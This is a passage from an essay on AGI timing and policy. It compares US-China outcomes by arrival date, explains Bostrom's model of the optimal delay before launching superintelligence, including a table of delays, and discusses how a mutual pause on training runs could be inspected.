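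If China's chance stayed at 10% in 2045 and the United States gained the difference, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power would rise from 75% to about 90%, moving 2045 from worst to best of the three dates on that measure. Its overall score would reach about 0.19, still below the score for 2027. But Mia's figure for good values also depends partly on who wins, and raising it by an eighth would put 2045 ahead of 2027, though still behind 2035.

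It is hard to say whether China would be that likely to lead in 2045. It may be able to make its own advanced chips by then and may build factories faster than the United States. But Moonshot's models are already close to the American ones, so a small lead could change hands well before 2035, and Chan's evidence suggests that the Chinese government is not trying to reach AGI first. The political half of the assumption is weaker still, because Xi Jinping would turn 92 in 2045 and nobody knows what kind of government China or the United States will have by then.

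The scores also measure something other than stability, since a world in which one state peacefully dominated all the others could be very stable and still score badly. Forethought's researchers would be right to dislike such a world. The figures in the table's second column are the relevant ones for the risk of war, and they barely change with AGI's arrival date.

### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then pausing

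Bostrom is less willing to wait because he counts the people who would die in the meantime, about 170,000 every day. His paper considers only the interests of people alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it led to medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years.

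If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching gives people more expected years of life whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting reduces the risk of disaster, but some people die before they can benefit. His formula for the best delay, in its simplest form, gives these results:

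| Risk of disaster if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

Long delays make sense in this model when the risk is high and safety research makes steady, moderate progress. If progress is very slow, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough. When the risk is so close to certain that safety research can't lower it in time, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

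How long a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on values. With the same 20% starting risk and rate of preparation, the recommended delay under Bostrom's formula is less than four months, compared with 14 years in the earlier illustration with a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe. The difference comes almost entirely from counting ordinary deaths. A person with a life expectancy of 40 years has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is close to the yearly risk at which waiting stopped being worthwhile in that illustration.

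Extinction, though, is a different loss from ordinary deaths, because it leaves nobody to carry on. Anyone who cares about future generations therefore has a reason to wait much longer. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best on that view if they make extinction less likely, but here he leaves that view for later work. His argument also depends heavily on his figure of 1,400 years, since a person who doubts that superintelligence would cure ageing has much less to gain from an early launch.

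The best date differs even among people alive now. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old would lose little by it. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would shorten the delay further. He also tests several changes that make people more cautious, such as caring less about the distant future or valuing their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. These lengthen the delays, but seldom by enough to change the general pattern.

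Bostrom's main opponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book calls for a global ban. They think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Much of their disagreement with him is therefore about the size of the risk and how quickly research can reduce it. Someone who applied Bostrom's formula to their figures would also conclude that it is better to wait, or never to launch.

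Bostrom separates the time it takes to build AGI from a deliberate pause before its owners deploy it widely. Researchers would learn fastest in the first weeks and months after AGI was built, because they could test the real system and use it to help with their research. In many of his cases, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

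That advice suits a single developer better than two hostile states. The leader would pause when it had an AGI but had not yet used it, and its rival would have to believe that the leader was only running tests. In the theory of preventive war, this is when the rival has the most reason to attack. Bostrom partly addresses this problem by considering that AI might raise the danger of war as AGI gets close. He finds that if people's yearly risk of death doubled, the best pauses would be somewhat shorter.

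He also suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that the biggest data centres were idle. This would need less new technology than any other agreement discussed here, because inspectors who are allowed inside a data centre can already tell whether its chips are running. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that a government that wanted to cheat could spread a training run over many smaller sites, perhaps with about 5,000 chips in each. Inspectors would therefore have to know where most of the world's AI chips were before the pause began, and finding them would take time.
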